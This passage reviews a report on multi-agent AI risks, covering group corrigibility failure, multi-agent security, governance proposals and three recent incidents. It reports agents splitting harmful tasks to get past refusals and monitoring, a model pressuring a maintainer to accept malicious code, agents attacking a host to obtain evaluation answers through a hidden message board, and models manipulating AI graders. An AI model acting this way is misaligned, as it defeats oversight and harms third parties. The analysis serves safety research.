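The section on emergent agency has no case study because the authors knew of no example in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent that posed an obvious risk. Yet the report's overview table lists case study 12, in which an attacker divides a harmful task between two models, under emergent agency. The text distinguishes emergence from "mere accumulations (as in Case Study 12, for example)". This most naturally means that the case is an accumulation, which contradicts the table. The authors may instead have meant the case as an example of emergence. A later passage on safety supports this reading, because it treats such combinations as the simplest kind of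 collective capability.

The figures partly support the table. On one harmful task, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time and the combination 43% of the time, far more than the sum of the separate rates. The combination therefore had a new capability, but the attacker supplied the goal and divided the work, so the experiment isn't evidence of emergent *agency*.

A later result shows how a group can lack a safety property that all its members have. An agent is corrigible if it accepts human correction, including being switched off. Suppose an agent is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. If it waits for a person who always judges correctly, it gains 10 half the time and loses nothing otherwise, so waiting is worth 5 on average, and the agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer.

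*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that this reason can disappear when other agents are present. In its introductory example, two nations' AI systems, A and B, detect a threat to undersea cables. Each can act at once or wait for approval.

| | B acts | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

With B switched off, A would get 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so A is corrigible on its own. It also waits if it expects B to wait. But if it expects B to act, it gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, so it acts too. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, because neither system gains by changing its choice alone. Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if even one stable outcome has an agent that would rather not wait, so the example shows only that the systems might act without permission. Both do best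 by waiting if they can trust each other to wait.

Corrigibility can fail in a group even when the agents are not rivals. In the paper's main model, all agents receive the same payoff, but the human sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough prefers to decide for itself. In one version, an agent waits for the human only if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 will wait, but if a second agent's action would add 0.15 to that value, the total is 0.55 and the first agent no longer waits. Corrigibility carries over to the group when the effects of the agents' actions add up, but Agrawal and colleagues show that even slight departures from this can break it.

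This result is about incentives and does not require the group to have a mind or goal of its own. Anderson mentions a finding by Shen and colleagues that is closer to emergent agency. They observed that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

### Multi-agent security

Multi-agent security covers attacks that become possible when many agents interact. Numbers alone can help an attacker, as when thousands of computers flood a website with traffic. Agents can also combine different skills or kinds of access, or piece together a secret from details that each reveal little.

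More agents also give attackers more targets, since an agent that can read its principal's messages or spend its principal's money is a way to reach that person. The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950. Case study 8 describes research in which harmful instructions spread from agent to agent, much as a computer worm does. In one simulation with up to a million agents, the number of steps needed to reach them all grew only logarithmically with the number of agents. If the number affected doubled at each step, instructions that started with one agent would reach more than a million in 20 steps.

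Agents that supervise other agents are targets too. In the report's marking experiment, the model tried to manipulate its AI scorer in about 4% of cases. When researchers trained the model further with the scorer's marks as the reward, attempts quickly became more common, so a selection pressure made a security weakness worse. Groups of agents can also improve security, because some can watch for intrusions and others can take over when one fails.

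### The factors in one event

Hammond and colleagues list the flash crash under two factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, but selection pressures and information asymmetries arguably contributed too. Competition had already favoured trading programs that acted too fast for people to supervise. When the large sale began, other traders could see contracts being sold but could not be sure why. The seller was protecting existing investments against a fall, but the same orders could have come from someone acting on bad news. This uncertainty gave cautious traders a reason to withdraw.

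The volume rule then created the feedback loop, and connections between markets spread the damage. According to FOW, the futures fell by about 3% in a few minutes. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, and a fund that tracks the same index also fell by 3%. A selling program that slowed when prices dropped would have weakened the loop. But other traders still would not have known why the contracts were for sale, and a fall in one market could still have spread to the other.

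## What the report recommends and how it has been received

Most of the programs in the flash crash did what their owners had built them to do, so testing each one alone would probably have missed the danger. Hammond and colleagues warn that developers test advanced AI agents this way. Their recommendations fall into three categories: evaluating how agents behave together, mitigating the risks from groups of agents, and collaborating with other disciplines.

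### Evaluation, mitigation and collaboration

Evaluators would test how well models cooperate and how easily other agents can exploit them. They would also check whether a group can do dangerous things that its members cannot do alone, such as getting round safeguards. Open-ended simulations might reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Researchers would also need to compare the results with real deployments, because much of the present evidence comes from simulations.

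Nobody can test every combination of models, because just ten models can form 120 groups of three and 210 groups of four, before counting groups that contain several copies of one model. Testers must therefore choose which groups to test, and the authors admit that researchers are still working out which chains of events to look for. Rival developers may also need to test their agents together without giving away commercial secrets. The authors suggest that government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help arrange this.

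The proposals for mitigation are mostly research directions. One is to extend to leading models the methods that get simple learning programs to reward each other for cooperating. Another is information design, or deciding what each agent learns and when. Agents could also use their potential to be transparent. For example, a seller could prove its costs to a buyer. Other work would develop secure protocols for interactions between agents and make networks robust to a few malicious members.

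The report recommends collaboration with other fields because they have met similar problems. Financial regulators already supervise markets full of automated traders, and biologists and complexity researchers study how harmful patterns arise in large populations. Lawyers and philosophers can help settle who is responsible when no single system caused the harm.

### Proposals for governance

A company that deploys AI agents quickly keeps the profit, but others suffer much of the harm if those agents destabilise a market or a network. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect private companies to do too little about many multi-agent risks on their own. They want governments and other funders to pay for research, offer prizes for finding faults and build shared facilities for experiments.

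The report suggests addressing hidden dependencies with better records. These include "ecosystem graphs", which map how datasets, models and products depend on one another, and "reward reports", which document agents that keep learning after release. Suppose a hospital, its main supplier and its insurer buy agents from different vendors that all use the same underlying model. A fault in that model could disable all three organisations at once, and none of them could see this from its own contracts.

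Agents may also need shared infrastructure, much as the internet needed common protocols. An identifier could link an agent to the person or company behind it, so that other agents could check its record and investigators could trace harm to its source. A way to undo an agent's actions could stop a mistake from escalating. Companies will probably develop communication protocols on their own because these make agents more useful, but governments may have to support tools for reporting incidents, which mainly benefit other people.

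Limits on deployment act more directly. In financial markets, a circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices move too far, which interrupts a feedback loop and gives people time to investigate. The two Amazon sellers multiplied their book's price by about 1.268 a day. A rule that paused repricing once a price had doubled within a week would have stopped them after three rounds (1.268³ ≈ 2.04). Development standards could also discourage training that rewards deception. Such limits are hard to enforce when anyone can download a model, or when agents and their developers are in different countries.

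The last proposal is to make society more resilient. Some customs work only because people have limited time. Restaurants can take free bookings because hardly anyone would reserve a table at every restaurant in town, but an AI assistant could do so in minutes and later cancel all but one. Assistants that instantly move savings to the best interest rate could similarly start a bank run. The report recommends finding such weak points early and designing critical systems to fail gradually.

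### Who pays for the harm?

Suppose two retailers' ordering agents react to each other, flood a small supplier with orders and then cancel them all, and the supplier loses £90,000. To recover the money, the supplier must first establish who is responsible for each agent. Liability often depends on whether someone breached a duty to take reasonable care. If neither the developers nor the retailers intended the harm or should have expected it, there may be no one liable, and the supplier bears the loss. Courts have so far given little guidance on what people should expect of AI agents.

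If a court finds both retailers careless, it still has to divide the £90,000 between them, though neither agent would have done the damage alone. Hammond and colleagues point to an existing rule, joint and several liability. The supplier could recover the full sum from either retailer, which could then seek a contribution from the other. This protects the supplier if one retailer goes bankrupt, but not if the court finds nobody liable. Joint testing might help with that, because once careful companies routinely test agents together, a company that skips the tests will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

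The report also predicts that moral accountability will become diffuse when several AI systems contribute to a decision, just as people often feel less responsible when others could act. It calls for ways to divide credit and blame that give each agent a reason to prevent collective harm.

The report's other main ethical concern is agentic inequality. People with stronger agents, or more of them, could out-negotiate or exploit everyone else. The gap may widen if models perform better with more computing power at the time of use, because richer customers could then buy better negotiating agents. Governments could narrow the gap by subsidising access.

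### Is alignment enough?

Under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", Hammond and colleagues argue that agents can each serve their principals faithfully and still cause a disaster together. An optimist could answer that capable agents would negotiate to avoid this. In the shared well example, both farmers would want their agents to make a deal, and agents that bargain well and can commit to a deal should reach the 3, 3 outcome. On this view, most multi-agent failures come from a lack of skill and will disappear as models improve.

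The authors accept part of this. They expect miscoordination to fade and think AI systems could help settle conflicts by mediating, monitoring agreements or finding compromises that people had missed. But they point out that the selfish incentives behind a conflict give each side a reason to use AI to gain an advantage. And agents that solve our cooperation problems may face harder ones of their own, just as adults can stop children fighting and still fight each other.

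The optimist's case depends heavily on the power to make binding agreements, which intelligence alone does not provide. It also requires agents to know enough about each other. The buyer in the earlier example lost half the possible trades, however well it reasoned, because it could not verify the seller's cost. Negotiation could resolve many conflicts if agents had reliable ways to prove claims and keep promises, and several of the mitigation proposals try to supply them. It would not prevent collusion, because companies form a cartel by negotiating successfully with each other, and better bargaining between them would leave their customers worse off.

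One agent could also act for several principals. A single agent working for both farmers would choose 3, 3 without any bargaining. It would still need a fair way to weigh the farmers' wishes when they conflict, and philosophers disagree about whether adding up preferences is right. Bitter rivals may also refuse to share an agent. For such cases, the report mentions not deploying agents at all.

### Who has used the report

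The report has been taken up most clearly in a database of AI risks run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) draws 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including the CAIF report, and classifies them into 24 subdomains. The definition of one subdomain, "multi-agent risks", mentions conflict, collusion, cascading failures, selection pressures, security vulnerabilities and a lack of shared information and trust. This list is close to the report's own but omits miscoordination and emergent agency.

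Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* lists the multi-agent risks subdomain among the changes in an update that brought the database to 65 documents. The database reached that size in April 2025, two months after CAIF published the report, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The timing and wording suggest that the report influenced the change, but don't prove it. Multi-agent risks appeared in only 7% of 74 documents, or about five. Slattery and colleagues cite the report when they suggest that future lists should give these risks more attention.

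Designers of benchmarks, or standard tests, have given the subject more attention. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites the report's seven risk factors when it defines multi-agent risks as one of ten categories. Of the 40 benchmarks it analyses, nine test for unsafe behaviour that arises between agents, such as collusion.

The number of benchmarks is a poor guide to how much they reveal. Thirty-four of the 40 run in simplified, isolated environments, and Li and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour is consistently more common in more realistic tests. They also ran twelve models through four benchmarks and found no evidence that the safety rankings agreed (the agreement score was 0.10, where 1 would mean identical rankings). None of the four was a multi-agent benchmark, so even single-agent tests give conflicting results.

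The Australian government commissioned a study of the same subject, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues), published in August 2026. It classifies deployments by who governs the agents. An insurer that runs every agent in its claims system can change or stop any of them. In a marketplace that several companies share, each company controls only its own agents, and clashing incentives cause new failures. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents. The study identifies who could act on each risk but makes no policy recommendations.

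Reid and colleagues work at the Gradient Institute, which had already warned in an earlier publication, *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*, that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. They also cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, for the finding that interactions between agents add further risks. This finding agrees with the CAIF report, but that does not establish that the assessment drew on it.

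### Weaknesses as a guide to policy

The report does not rank its risks by likelihood or severity, so a government that can afford only one measure cannot tell from it whether to fund joint tests or agent identifiers. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not rank risks this way either. The CAIF report also says less than the Australian study about who should act on each risk.

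Regulators could not easily rank the risk factors by counting incidents, because the factors overlap. The report's neglect of benefits matters most for its proposed limits on deployment, because a ban also prevents whatever good the agents would have done. Small experiments on models such as GPT-3.5 can't show which remedies today's agents need.

### Three incidents

In August 2026 Anderson, CAIF's research strategist, argued that earlier work, including the report, had anticipated three recent incidents. In the first, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, a hacking group used Anthropic's Claude models for cyber espionage. One agent broke the work into harmless-looking tasks for others to carry out, which got past both the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring.

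The incident closely matches the report's warning that attackers could divide a cyberattack into steps for different models to execute separately. Hammond and colleagues based that warning on published research, so they do not deserve sole credit for it. The hackers supplied the goal, so the incident is not evidence that a group of agents can form a goal of its own.

On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack during cybersecurity testing by pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Agents in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories, and some used accounts that other agents had created. The coordination fits the Cooperative AI Foundation report's definition of collusion, but a single agent could have put the same pressure on the maintainer.

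The next day, OpenAI researchers described how their agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents set up a hidden message board on a compromised internal system, shared attack methods and cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing it, and the agents eventually set it up again.

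This too was collusion, because the agents were supposed to work independently. It also bears on a disagreement described in the report. Some researchers had argued that developers could easily prevent collusion, for instance by restricting how agents communicate. Hammond and colleagues replied that hardly anyone had tested this. In this case, OpenAI's agents found a communication channel that nobody had meant to give them, and Hugging Face was harmed as a result.

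The incident is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these evaluations and was using models that were less likely to refuse cyberattack requests. It is also unclear how much the group contributed. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The shared methods helped them, but in a separate Anthropic test, coordinated swarms found about as many software vulnerabilities as individual agents that processed the same amount of text. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks. Outside investigations were still under way in late August.

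None of the three incidents tests the claim that alignment is not enough, because none involved agents faithfully serving legitimate principals. OpenAI's agents and Mythos 5 went beyond what their developers wanted, and the Claude agents were working for criminals.

CAIF is also judging its own report. The report identified mechanisms that later appeared in real attacks, but its three failure modes and seven broad risk factors would fit many possible incidents, and it gave no dates, probabilities or frequencies to check them against. Anderson also credits another paper, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which warned of rogue swarms and of agents that work together to manipulate people.

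### How far developers test agents together

In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no security tests of leading models that covered more than one system at a time. By late August 2026 little had changed in system cards, where developers describe their tests of a new model. Anderson found only two exceptions: Vending Bench Arena, the simulated business competition, and some basic tests of multi-agent capability in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. Capability tests measure what agents can achieve together, not whether they will collude or copy one another's misconduct. Anthropic's separate experiments on markets, swarms and rival agents go much further than these tests.

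Monitoring has a similar gap. As far as Anderson knows, every current system examines one agent's record at a time. Makins and colleagues found that this fails when an attacker divides a harmful task among several agents. Anderson also recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they watch, since similar models may fail together.

Developers have begun to train agents to work together. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to one another during the Hugging Face attack. Claude's lies and cartels in Vending Bench Arena suggest that training agents to resist other agents is also risky. Anderson doubts that an extra AI grader would solve the problem. If bad behaviour still earns high rewards, agents may learn to hide it or collude to deceive the grader.
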